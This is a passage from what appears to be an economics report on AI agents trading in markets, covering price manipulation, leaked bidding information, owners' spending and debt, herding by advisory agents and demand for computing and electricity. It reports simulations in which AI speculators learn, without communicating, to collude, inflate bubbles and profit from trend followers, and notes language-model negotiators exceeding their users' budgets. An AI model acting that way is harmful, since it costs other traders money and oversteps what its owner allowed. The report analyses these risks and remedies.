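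These markets can still be useful when some traders manipulate them. Suppose a laboratory runs 40 experiments a year and 8 succeed. If honest prices would raise that to 12, manipulators could fill up to 13 of the 40 places with hopeless projects and the laboratory would still do no worse than it did without the market. The market would look much less favourable if a project could do harm as well as waste money, or if the laboratory was already good at choosing. Other agents can also profit by betting against a manipulator if they have enough credits and know that the price is wrong.

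### Speculators who exploit trends

Agents might also learn to move prices without anyone telling them to. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes simulations he ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. Their AI speculators receive news about an asset's value and learn to trade by Q-learning. Each speculator keeps a table of the estimated profit from every action in every market situation, and updates it after each action based on the result.

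In one set of experiments, AI speculators learned to trade less aggressively on their information, which earned them more than competing would have. In calm markets, each held back because trading harder would set off aggressive trading by the others. In very noisy markets, they held back because a few bad results had taught them to avoid aggressive trading, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices contained less information, so outsiders who relied on them would learn less.

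In a second set of experiments, speculators could also plan by predicting how today's trades would change tomorrow's market. The other traders included trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Suppose good news raises an asset's true value from $100 to $105. The speculators buy until the price is $108, trend followers join in, and the price reaches $112. The speculators then sell, and the price returns to $105. A trend follower who bought at $112 loses $7.

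Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that coordinating to create a bubble is hard. Once the price is far too high, each speculator wants to sell before the others. If one disrupts the plan early, no bubble forms and the others have little means of punishing it. The simulated speculators nevertheless learned to cooperate without communicating, by changing how they traded when the price crossed certain thresholds. They settled on these destabilising strategies when there was a lot of trend following.

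Goldstein argues that such experiments are more credible than laboratory experiments on people, because the algorithms have no information about whether the market is real. But the rest of the market is simulated, and real trend followers might run out of money or stop following trends after enough losses. Researchers also lack data on which traders use which algorithms, as Goldstein says, so nobody can yet check the result against real prices.

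Many AI agents now run on language models, which may behave differently from Q-learners. Ouyang and Sui (2026) found in *Dissecting AI Trading* that changing AI traders' instructions considerably changed the size of bubbles in experimental markets. Bubbles may therefore depend as much on the instructions owners give their agents as on the agents' ability to plan.

### Tokens linked to agent social networks

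Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and the price of a token named after it, MOLT, soon rose sharply. People could buy the token too, and many were fascinated by what the agents were posting, so the rise isn't clear evidence that agents moved a price people care about.

To work out how much of the rise came from people, researchers would have to separate human buyers from agents. Suppose net purchases during the rise were $10 million, with $6 million from accounts known to be run by people, $1 million from known agents and $3 million from unidentified wallets. People would then account for between 60% and 90% of the buying. Even then, the agents' share might overstate their role, since an agent may buy a token because its owner told it to.

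Agents could also have influenced MOLT's price without trading, by praising the token in posts that led people to buy it. This could happen even if no agent had a wallet. Without a breakdown of the buyers, the rise in MOLT mainly shows that people were excited about AI agents.

### What bids reveal about owners

An agent can also give away its owner's private information while bargaining. In Anthropic's office market, an agent that could spend up to $100 on a bicycle opened with an offer of $55. If it always opened at 55% of its limit, a seller who knew this could work out the limit and hold out for more than the $65 the bicycle sold for. A seller would learn little from one deal, but might know the model's habits well after bargaining with a thousand copies of it.

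The leak can also affect markets where the agent isn't trading. If the furniture chain usually buys one timber forecast a month and then orders 20, the data agent's owner may guess that the chain is planning a large purchase and buy timber first. If this raises the price by $3 per cubic metre and the chain needs 10,000 cubic metres, it pays $30,000 more.

Researchers could measure how much agents' bids for forecasts reveal about their firms' plans by recruiting 200 volunteer firms. They would secretly tell a random half to plan a large timber purchase, then let every firm's agent buy forecasts as it chose. Observers would see only the agents' bids and earn money for correctly guessing which firms had the plan. An observer guessing at random would be right about roughly 100 firms and would have less than a 1% chance of being right about 120 or more. The researchers could then repeat the test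 with agents that vary their opening bids or buy some forecasts they don't need, to measure how well each method hides the plan and how much money it costs.

### Secrecy, delay and bans

If the operator kept all prices secret, outsiders couldn't react to them, but they would also lose any useful warning of a real shortage. Secrecy is also never complete, because each agent can tell its owner what it paid.

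Publishing prices a day late would deal with brief errors, because the price would usually have recovered by then. But owners with agents in the market would still see prices immediately and could trade timber on them before anyone else. Delay is also dangerous for lenders, because if a token collapses while the lender still uses yesterday's price, borrowers can exploit the outdated price as they exploit a fixed one.

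A ban on using agent markets' prices as reference prices would be more practical for loans. A regulator could forbid licensed lenders to value collateral by the price in a single small market, and could check compliance by reading the contracts. The ban would be harder to enforce against automated lending services that anyone can set up on a blockchain. Lenders could also limit how much they lend against an asset to what they could get by selling it. In the example, that would rule out almost all the loans, because the pool holds only $100,000.

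Under these rules, a timber trader could still draw her own conclusions from a published price. But the rules would prevent the most dangerous case, in which a contract forces sales before anyone has asked whether the price makes sense.

### Isolating the effect of a price

It is hard to measure how much people react to a price, because the news that moves it may also move other prices. If a storm closes a port, shipping data and timber may both become more expensive even if no timber trader looks at the data price. Researchers therefore need price changes that aren't caused by news. In an article published by SmartCompany, Goldstein gives the example of a fund that sells a large block of shares only because its investors want their money back.

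The operator of the report market could create similar changes by giving test agents credits to buy shipping data for ports chosen at random. It would publish half of the resulting price jumps, hide the rest, and forbid resale of the data so that arbitrage couldn't pass the changes on to timber prices. If timber prices moved more after the published jumps than after the hidden ones, people or their programs would be reacting to the price itself. If timber prices typically vary by 0.5% in an hour, researchers would need about 400 published jumps and 400 hidden ones for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1%.

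The experiment would mislead people who may lose money, so the operator would have to keep the jumps small and tell traders in advance that some would be artificial. The warning would make traders more cautious, so the result would probably understate how strongly they react to prices they believe.

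## How agents' gains and losses reach their owners

When an agent makes a profit, its owner can spend the money, or may feel rich enough to spend more of their salary. Shops and home sellers then receive more money, even if they have never dealt with an agent. Economists measure the owner's response by the marginal propensity to consume, the share of each extra dollar that a person spends instead of saving. If an owner gains $1,000 and spends $90 more as a result, their marginal propensity to consume is 0.09.

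### Spending after cryptocurrency gains

The closest evidence comes from cryptocurrency, another digital asset on which people can gain or lose a lot quickly. In *The Effects of Cryptocurrency Wealth on Household Consumption and Investment*, Aiello, Baker and colleagues (2024) studied the bank and card records of 165,609 American households from 2014 to 2023. They identified cryptocurrency investors by their transfers to and from exchanges, and estimated each household's holdings by assuming it bought a mix of bitcoin and ether.

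Comparing gains with spending directly could mislead, because some people change their holdings ahead of a large purchase. The researchers therefore counted only the gains each household would have made if it had left its holdings from a year earlier unchanged. Households spent about 9 cents more for each extra dollar of these gains. Earlier research had found about 4 cents for gains on shares and 50 cents for lottery winnings.

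Cryptocurrency investors seem to spend more freely in general, since they also spent 7 cents of each dollar their shares gained, compared with 5 cents for other households. Saving habits made a bigger difference. Households that usually saved little spent 14 cents of each dollar of cryptocurrency gains, while those that saved a lot spent 5 cents. Households cut their spending after losses by about as much as they raised it after gains.

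These estimates leave out 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic cut spending most among the households most likely to have large gains. Including those years makes the estimated response negative. The paper also estimates that cryptocurrency gains were adding $70 billion to $100 billion to American spending at their peak in early 2021. That figure is open to doubt because it applies the response from normal years to a year when the pandemic was still holding spending down.

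The gains also reached people who owned no cryptocurrency, through house prices. Bitcoin rose from $954 to $14,003 during 2017. Aiello and colleagues compared the third of counties with the most cryptocurrency wealth per household before the boom to the third with the least. House prices had been moving in parallel in the two groups, but afterwards they grew about 0.43 percentage points faster in the counties with the most cryptocurrency wealth. In a second test, covering 2015 to 2023, a cryptocurrency gain of $1,000 per household raised a county's typical house price by about $150 within three months.

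### From cryptocurrency to agents' profits

Owners might spend a larger share of their agents' profits than people spent of their cryptocurrency gains, because owners would receive much of the money as cash. Most of the cryptocurrency gains were only on paper, and people spend about three times as large a share of a one-off payment, such as a stimulus cheque, as they did of those gains. If the owners in the report market earned $40 million a year, they might spend between $3.6 million and $11 million more. But many of them would be companies, which might keep the profit or use it to rent more processors.

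An agent that drives a harder bargain makes its owner richer at another owner's expense, whereas a rise in the price of bitcoin makes every holder richer. Suppose $1 million passes this way from owners who spend 14 cents of each extra dollar to owners who spend 5 cents. The losers cut their spending by $140,000 and the winners raise theirs by $50,000, so total spending falls by $90,000 even though total wealth is unchanged. Trade that creates new value, like the cheaper varnish order, does make owners richer overall.

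The sums are tiny at present. Hodge's upper estimate of agent spending over x402 is $11,000 a month. Even if all of that were profit, owners would spend only about $1,000 more a month, at 9 cents per dollar of profit.

### A loss on borrowed money

Losses can travel further than gains if owners borrow. Suppose an owner has $100,000, mostly in shares, and gives an agent $10,000 of it to trade with. If the agent doesn't borrow, the owner can't lose more than $10,000 on its trades. Now suppose the agent also borrows $40,000, and the owner pledges the other $90,000 as security. The agent holds $50,000 of positions when prices fall by 30%:

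| | No borrowing | $40,000 borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's positions before the fall | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Left of the owner's stake | $7,000 | $0 |
| Owed from the owner's other assets | $0 | $5,000 |

The owner has to pay the lender $5,000 even if the agent closes its positions at once, and more to keep them open. If the lender requires the owner's own money to make up at least 20% of the $35,000 that the positions are now worth, the debt can't exceed $28,000. The owner then has to repay $12,000 and will probably sell shares to do it. If 1,000 owners each do this, they sell $12 million of shares. That would hardly affect the share price of a large company, but it could move the price of a small one that many of them own.

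If owners can't pay, the lender takes the loss. Suppose one lender made all 1,000 loans, $40 million in total, and has $3 million of capital to absorb losses. If 600 owners have also lost their other savings and each fail to repay $5,000, the lender's capital is gone. It may then have to demand early repayment from borrowers who have nothing to do with agents. The lenders described earlier, which value collateral at a thin market's price, could set off these losses even if the price falls only temporarily.

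Some exchanges pass unpaid losses to other traders. The cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid forcibly closed about $2.1 billion of positions in 11 minutes during the crash of 10 October 2025, according to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026). When a trader's collateral didn't cover the loss, the exchange closed winning traders' positions and used part of their profits to cover the rest, which it did in 16 rounds. The same rule would apply to AI agents, so an owner whose agent had bet correctly could still lose money because other owners had borrowed too much.

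### Who owes an agent's debts

Because an AI agent isn't a legal person, its debts generally fall on whoever authorised it to trade. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two parties' programs can form a binding contract even if no person has looked at the terms. Ordinary contract law therefore still applies to the agents' owners. Anthropic writes that legal frameworks for agents that transact for people "simply don't exist yet", which is fair if it refers to rules written specially for such agents.

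How much a lender can take depends on who the owner is and what the loan agreement allows. If the research company is a limited company, a lender can claim the company's assets but not its founder's house, unless the founder guaranteed the loan. A lender can also agree to lend without recourse, which means it can take only the agent's account. Automated lending services on blockchains often lend on these terms in practice, because they don't identify the borrower.

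An owner can also owe a large sum without borrowing, as when the data agent's invented shipping figures cost the furniture chain $50,000. Limiting the owner's liability to the balance in the agent's account would protect the owner's savings but leave the furniture chain with nearly all of the loss.

### Selling without debt

Agents that manage their owners' savings could cause heavy selling even if nobody borrows. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage between 1% and 15% of all shares for ordinary clients. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. They can hold only cash and shares in 20 large companies. Every day they assess each share, check their clients' risk and trade. They trade more after large price moves, because that is when clients open the app.

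Half of the agents keep each portfolio's volatility below a target. For a client who normally has 60% of their money in shares, the target is 12% a year, so if volatility rises to 24%, the agent sells half the shares. Thirty percent of agents sell half of a client's shares whenever the portfolio is more than 15% below its peak. Each rule is sensible for a single client, but a fall in prices can trigger the rules for thousands of clients on the same day, and the resulting sales push prices down further.

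Kohli used daily share returns from 1990 to 2022 and set the agents to replace their portfolios about once a year, roughly as often as real households do. When agents managed 5% of the market, their trades lowered the share index by at least 1.41% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The figure was 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Another part of the paper gives 1.95% for what appears to be the same 5% set-up, so the exact numbers depend a good deal on chance.

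The agents caused falls about one and a half to two times as large as those caused by automated advisers with the same views that review each client monthly, on staggered dates. Ordinary measures of volatility barely showed the danger, as in Aldridge's model of herding.

#### Shared models and shared rules

Kohli also tested the common worry that millions of agents built on a few AI models will all think alike. The number of independent investors that the agents' views amount to is

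*N* = 1 / [(1 − *h*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*)]

where *h* is the share of the variation in agents' views that is personal to each client, *ρ* is the share of the rest that is common to all models, and *H* is the concentration of model providers, which is 1 if one provider serves everybody. Kohli assumes that *h* is 0.4, takes 0.48 for *ρ* from research on real models, and calculates that *H* is 0.66 from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the market. The result is 2.0. However many clients they serve, the agents' views vary as if there were only two investors, and even an unlimited number of equal providers would raise the figure to just 3.5.

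Yet greater concentration among providers didn't make market-wide falls worse. An agent that favours one company's shares mostly pays for them by selling another's, so agents with shared views push some prices up and others down. The whole market falls when agents sell shares for cash, which they do in this model mainly because of their risk rules.

This depends on what the shared models agree or disagree about. When Kohli gave a false pessimistic signal to the agents of a single provider, the market fell by up to 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, and by 0.19% if it served 10%. The simulation can't show whether real language models would all become pessimistic about shares at the same time.

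In replays of past crashes, agents made sudden falls deeper. With 10% of the market, they would have deepened the early 2020 fall from 39.7% to about 48%. In the slower crisis of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the lowest point was about 1.5 percentage points higher than without them.

Kohli tested several remedies with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Remedy | Change in the falls that agents cause |
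|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | None |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Cap the agents' daily trading when it surges | −35% |
| Vary the risk rules from client to client | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. The best choice also depends on the rule. Varying the settings worked well against volatility targets but did little against rules that sell after a loss. Slower selling worked better against those rules.

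The simulation leaves out traders who look for bargains when agents sell. These traders could soften the falls, or deepen them by selling ahead of the agents. The simulation also leaves out borrowing, which would probably add forced sales to the voluntary ones. Since Kohli's agents trade ordinary shares alongside people, a boundary around a separate agent market would not limit their selling.

### Results with real money

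So far, agents that trade with real money have mostly lost money. In the first Alpha Arena contest, which ended in November 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that Qwen3 Max made $2,232 and DeepSeek made $489, while the other four lost between $3,081 and $6,267. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* matches this on the winners but gives different balances for the losers. In both reports, the six models' combined loss was between 28% and 30% of their starting money.

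A week before the end, both winners had doubled their money, but their owners could not count on that $10,000 paper profit, which soon shrank. A later contest in technology shares had a single winner, Grok 4.2, according to 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026). An earlier version of Grok had lost around half its stake in the first contest. Two weeks of trading is too short to separate skill from luck, and newer models have replaced all of these models.

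Owners did no better in a much larger study by Barton and colleagues, which covered 3,505 accounts whose agents traded cryptocurrency tokens with their owners' money for 21 days in early 2026. The median account lost about half its money, and only 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Together, owners withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so most of the money must have been in accounts that did better than the median.

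The researchers counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. Many of these may have been ordinary busy periods rather than panics, because the agents averaged about 100 trades every ten minutes.

### Unequal agents

Some owners will lose because another owner has a better agent. In two of the four versions of its office market, Anthropic secretly assigned each employee an agent at random, with equal odds of Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, Opus agents completed about two more deals each than Haiku agents. For the same item, they got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

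The employees didn't seem to notice, and rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so an owner with a weak agent couldn't have made up for it with better instructions.

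In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate over consumer goods and found a similar imbalance. Some models won much better terms than others, and some exceeded their user's budget or accepted unreasonable deals.

If the office results held elsewhere, an owner whose weaker agent made 1,000 small purchases a year would overpay by about $2,450, or $2.45 per purchase. Tomašev and colleagues expect small advantages to add up like this. Richer owners can more easily afford strong agents, and owners who don't notice their losses have little reason to switch to a stronger one.

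But a more expensive model isn't always worth the money. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 trading situations with three leading models, they found no significant difference in the quality of the decisions, although one model cost $204 to run and another cost $8. A better model seems to help more in dealing directly with a weaker agent than in predicting a price that nobody can predict well. How owners control their agents may also matter. In the 21-day trial, 41% of the 87 owners who used only the settings and never chatted with their agent made a profit, though these owners may have been more careful to begin with.

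### Closing the loss route

The simplest protection is a prefunded account without recourse. The owner deposits $10,000, the agent can't spend any more of the owner's money, and nobody can claim the owner's other assets to cover the agent's trading debts. If the agent borrows another $40,000 and its $50,000 of positions fall by 30%, the lender bears the $5,000 shortfall. Lenders would therefore lend less, or sell the agent's positions sooner, which could speed up a crash inside the agent market. The operator also can't easily tell whether the owner raised the $10,000 with a credit card or a second mortgage.

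A ban on pledging agent balances would prevent an owner from using, say, 10,000 credits as security for a bank loan and buying shares with the money. Without the ban, if the credits collapsed in value, the bank might demand repayment and force the owner to sell the shares. Regulators could enforce the ban fairly well at banks by inspecting their loans. They would have more trouble with anonymous lending services, or with a bank that makes an unsecured loan based on the owner's agent profits.

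Borrowing limits reduce how much an agent can lose beyond its stake. An agent whose positions are worth five times its stake loses the whole stake if they fall 20%, but if they were worth only twice the stake, it would take a 50% fall. With a stake of $10,000, a limit of two would cap positions at $20,000, so a 30% fall would lose $6,000, which the stake could cover.

The limit should be built into the trading software, since instructions to the agent may not work. Barton and colleagues studied a second group of agents, which could borrow and traded mostly with simulated money at live prices. Their positions were typically five times the money behind them in both calm and volatile markets, and the owner's risk setting strongly influenced this multiple. Forced closures ended only 3.2% of positions but accounted for 74% of all losses.

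The researchers required agents to calculate, before each trade, how far the price could move before a forced closure. Agents did so less than half the time, and 5.8% of those trades ended in forced closure, compared with 1.2% of the others. The researchers calculated that an automatic order to sell at a fixed loss or profit, by contrast, would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position.

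Together, these three rules could keep most trading losses within the owner's stake. They would not stop owners from spending their gains on houses or losing the stake itself. If a million owners each lost $10,000 of their own money, nobody would have to sell anything to repay a lender. But those owners would cut their spending by $1.1 billion, based on Aiello and colleagues' estimate of 11 cents per dollar lost. An operator could reduce this cut by limiting each stake to a small part of the owner's wealth, if owners were willing to disclose their wealth.

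### Measuring the effect on owners

An experiment on spending would be expensive. Suppose an operator paid a random half of its agents' owners a $500 bonus on top of their agents' profits. If owners spend 9 cents of each extra dollar, those who got the bonus would spend $45 more. If households' quarterly spending varies by $5,000 for other reasons, researchers would need nearly 200,000 owners in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a $5,000 bonus they would need only about 2,000 in each group, but the bonuses would cost almost $10 million.

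A cheaper approach would be to link agent accounts to bank records, with the owners' consent, and repeat what Aiello and colleagues did for cryptocurrency. The records should show how much of each owner's wealth is in agent accounts and whether profits arrive as cash. Researchers should also distinguish between owners who gained from a general rise in prices and those who gained at another owner's expense, because only the first kind of gain clearly adds to total spending.

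The most important figure for losses is how much owners have borrowed, both through their agents and to fund them. Lenders could report the total and how much of it they can recover from owners' other assets. If the total were small compared with the owners' stakes, the owners would bear most losses themselves.

Regulators would need agents' combined daily orders to measure the risk of agents selling together. Kohli suggests that platforms add up their clients' trades and share only the totals, with a little random noise to protect privacy. Across 240 simulated economies, an index combining these totals with share prices and the effect of trades on prices predicted about 56% of the variation in later price falls caused by agents. The concentration of model providers predicted none of this variation.

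## Competition for computing power and electricity

An agent uses a processor whenever it reads an offer, checks a dataset or writes a reply. If two agents in the report market haggle for an hour over shipping data and fail to agree, their owners still owe a cloud company for the computing. Economists call this demand for processors "derived demand" because the agents need processors only to make something else that people want. The cloud company buys chips, memory and electricity, which phone makers and households also need.

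### How far prices rise

The effect on other buyers depends on the elasticities of supply, *s*, and demand, *d*. When the price rises by 1%, sellers increase output by *s*% and buyers cut their use by *d*%.

Suppose new customers raise demand by *x* percent at the old price, and the price then rises by *p* percent. Sellers supply *sp* percent more. Buyers want *x* percent more because of the new demand but *dp* percent less because of the higher price. The price settles where the two changes are equal, at *sp* = *x* − *dp*, so

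*p* = *x* / (*s* + *d*)

If demand for computing rises by 5% at any given price, with a supply elasticity of 0.2 and a demand elasticity of 0.1, the price rises by 5% / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 17%. Total computing grows by only 3.3%, because sellers can't add much and the higher price drives some use away. A university laboratory that spends $100,000 a year on computing and can't cut back pays about $17,000 more.

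These elasticities are illustrative, and the formula is an approximation that works best for small changes. Over several years, buyers and sellers can both adjust more. With elasticities of 2 and 0.5, the same shift would raise the price by just 2%.

### Power plants that nobody can build in time

Some of the clearest evidence on slow supply comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the electricity grid for 13 American states and Washington, DC. PJM pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand, and customers bear the cost. It buys this capacity in auctions, normally about three years in advance. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives these results:

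| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt per day | Total, $ billions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 2.2 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 14.7 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 16.1 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 16.4 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 16.4 |

A temporary cap held down the last three auction prices. The latest auction, in July 2026, left PJM about 6,800 megawatts short of its reliability target. New plants and upgrades supplied only 525 megawatts.

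PJM also calculated that without the cap, the price in that auction would have been 71% higher across most of the region, but PJM would have bought just 77 more megawatts, an increase of less than 0.1%. The calculation reuses the offers that sellers made under the cap, so it can't show how many plants investors would build if they expected high prices to last.

The weak response has several causes. PJM held the auction only 23 months before delivery, which leaves little time to build a large plant. PJM partly blames an earlier shortfall on "global supply chain friction". *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey, adds that investors don't know how many data centres will be built or how PJM will change its rules.

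Owners can respond faster by keeping old plants open than by building new ones. Energy Central reports that by the July 2025 auction, owners had cancelled plans to retire 17 generating units, which total about 1,100 megawatts. But they can cancel a retirement only once. New plants and upgrades accounted for 2,669 megawatts in that auction, then 774 and 525 in the next two, although prices stayed at the cap.

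### The data centres' share

Monitoring Analytics, the independent market monitor for the grid operator PJM, attributes $6.3 billion (38%) of the latest capacity auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion (46%) of the cost to data centres.

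Much of this money pays for expected demand. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centres, and Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of that was for data centres not yet built. PJM (2025) had raised its forecast of peak demand by 5,250 megawatts since the previous auction, and data centres accounted for nearly 5,100 megawatts of the increase. A forecast of a boom in agent trade could therefore raise electricity bills even if the boom never happens.

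Data centres don't explain the whole jump in prices. Before the 2025/26 auction, PJM changed how it rates the capacity of power plants, which contributed to a 9% fall in the capacity on offer. *Full of Cold Air*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), argues that PJM's auction design and models are the main reason that residents' power bills have risen by about 20%. It estimates that modelling errors alone will have cost $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its own model of the grid, so it has an interest in finding fault with PJM's.

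Both explanations can be largely right. When supply hardly responds to price, removing either the new data centres or the modelling errors might lower the price a lot. The two estimates may therefore overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake.

The share of costs that the monitor attributes to data centres is also much smaller across the wholesale market as a whole, which includes the electricity itself. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reports that PJM's wholesale costs had risen by 46% to $56.7 billion so far in 2026, and that data centres accounted for 9% of the total.

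### Household bills

Capacity is only part of a household's bill. PJM estimated that the July 2025 auction would raise some customers' bills by 1.5% to 5%, according to Energy Central. Prices in the latest auction are close to the previous year's, so they should change bills little when they take effect in June 2028. Rising capacity prices affect large businesses more. Utility Dive cites an energy company's estimate that a 10-megawatt industrial customer will pay about $70,000 a month for capacity in 2028, up from about $6,000 in 2024.

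Data centres can also lower bills by sharing the fixed cost of the grid. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour covers 10 cents of fixed cost. If a data centre buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours on the same terms, the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents each, and a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year saves $167. The saving disappears if the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on wires for the data centre, or if the extra demand raises the price of electricity by 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

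*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) found that growth in electricity use between 2019 and 2024 tended to lower states' average prices. The study covers all growth in consumption, not just data centres, and ends before customers began paying PJM's higher capacity prices in June 2025. Data centres are most likely to lower bills where the grid has spare capacity, and to raise them where it doesn't, as in PJM.

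### Memory, phones and rented chips

Memory makers can move production lines between products faster than they can build new factories. They have been switching lines to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, leaving less ordinary memory for phones and computers. Makers' revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose by 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew by about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Revenue per unit shipped was therefore about four and a half times as high. Part of that increase reflects a shift to more expensive products, but supply responded very little to higher prices.

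Shoppers are paying more as a result. In *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026), a Hong Kong shop manager told the news agency AFP that 16 gigabytes of memory used to cost HK$300 to HK$400 and now cost HK$1,500, and that business had halved. Samsung's finance chief expects the shortage to deepen in 2027 and last through 2028.

*AI capacity crunch drives up consumer tech costs, deepening China's deflation* (Shu, 2026) reports that Huawei, Oppo, Xiaomi and Apple have all raised the prices of some phones. Shu's industry source says that demand for phones isn't the cause. *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers* (Li, 2026) finds that makers of cheaper devices are suffering most. A $40 increase in the cost of memory would be 20% of the price of a $200 phone but only 4% of the price of a $1,000 one.

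Rental prices for AI chips are harder to interpret. In mid-October 2026, an hour on Nvidia's H100 cost $2.74 in an index of actual transactions, but the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius had just raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, and its prices for newer Nvidia chips by about 20%, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. One company's list prices are weak evidence about the whole market. Nebius also raised its rates for one kind of ordinary processor by 25% and for the accompanying memory by 41%, so a laboratory that rents no AI chips could still pay more.

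### How much comes from trade between agents

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). These figures describe AI or data centres in general, and most AI computing goes into training models and doing work that people order directly, which would continue if agents never traded.

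Payment records give a rough idea of how small a part of this demand comes from agents. By Hodge's upper estimate, buyers that are likely to be agents spend $11,000 a month over x402. If they spent all of it on renting H100 GPUs at $2.74 an hour, they could keep between five and six running around the clock. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, those GPUs would use about as much electricity as six American homes.

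An agent may also spend more on deciding than on buying. The most expensive model in the trading replays by Barton and colleagues cost about 49 cents per decision, several times a typical x402 payment. If agents had spent 49 cents on computing for each of the 136.7 million payments that Ling and colleagues examined, the computing would have used about 45 gigawatt-hours a year at the same rental price, or roughly 0.01% of the electricity data centres use. The true figure is probably much lower, since simple scripts made most of these payments.

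Nobody can yet make a good estimate of how much computing power and electricity all trade between AI agents uses, because much of that trade leaves no public record. Electricity meters and cloud bills don't show why a processor was running. A model provider can count the tokens (pieces of text) its models process, but it may not know whether an agent was bargaining with another owner's agent or helping its own user write a letter.

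Measurements of agent teams suggest that coordination can take a lot of computing power. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and systems of several agents about fifteen times as many. Part of that difference may arise because teams get harder tasks. Those agents also all worked for one user, so they didn't trade. Agents with different owners would also have to negotiate and check each other's work.

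Trade could still reduce the use of computing power if agents stopped repeating one another's work. Suppose a timber forecast takes 100 processor-hours when one system does everything. If the system buys data and code from other agents, the forecast takes 60, plus 10 for negotiating and checking. Trade then saves 30% per forecast, but total use still rises if sales grow by more than 43%. In the earlier example, trade cut the price of a forecast by 25%, from $400 to $300. Whether this would raise sales enough to increase total use depends on how many firms want forecasts but can't afford them at $400.

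An operator could measure the saving in computing time by forbidding agents to buy from each other on a random half of its orders, then comparing the processor-hours used with and without trading for reports of equal quality. It would also have to vary the price of reports to learn how much lower prices increase sales.

Competition between agents could waste some of the computing that specialisation saves. If two agents are dividing a $10 gain from a deal, one might spend an extra 50 cents on computing to get $6 instead of $5. If both do this, each still gets $5, and they have wasted a dollar of computing between them. Tomašev and colleagues, who expect agents to negotiate increasingly often, suggest viewing the extra computing and energy as "directed towards preference alignment and consensus building". That is reasonable when longer bargaining finds a delivery date that suits both sides,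 but not when the agents are only dividing a fixed sum.

If agent trade grew to 1% of data-centre use in 2030, it would affect chips more than electricity. It would use about 10 of the roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity that the world uses. But with the short-run elasticities used earlier, a 1% increase in demand for AI computing would raise its price by about 3.3%. The effect on electricity could still be noticeable where many data centres share a crowded grid.

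### Money that follows the price of computing

An agent currency whose value rises with the price of computing, such as the proposed ClawCoin token, would make agents less sensitive to that price. After a price rise, an agent that holds dollars can afford fewer processor-hours and may cut back, while one that holds compute-linked tokens can afford as many as before. If token-holding agents made up half of all demand and stopped responding to the price, the overall demand elasticity would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. A 5% shift in demand would then raise the price by 20% instead of 17%.

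The currency could also turn agents' savings into demand for processors. Unlike the issuer of a dollar stablecoin, an issuer that promised actual computing would have to reserve processors or be able to get them quickly. If agents held tokens for 10 million processor-hours and could claim them all within a month, the issuer would need about 13,700 processors running around the clock. It could rent them out until agents claimed their hours, but it would have to take them back during a rush of claims, when computing was probably already scarce.

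### Limits on the machines themselves

A ban on converting credits into dollars doesn't stop this competition, because owners pay for processors and electricity in ordinary money. The ban could reduce demand only by making the agent market less useful. To protect other users directly, a rule has to limit the use of these physical resources or charge for it.

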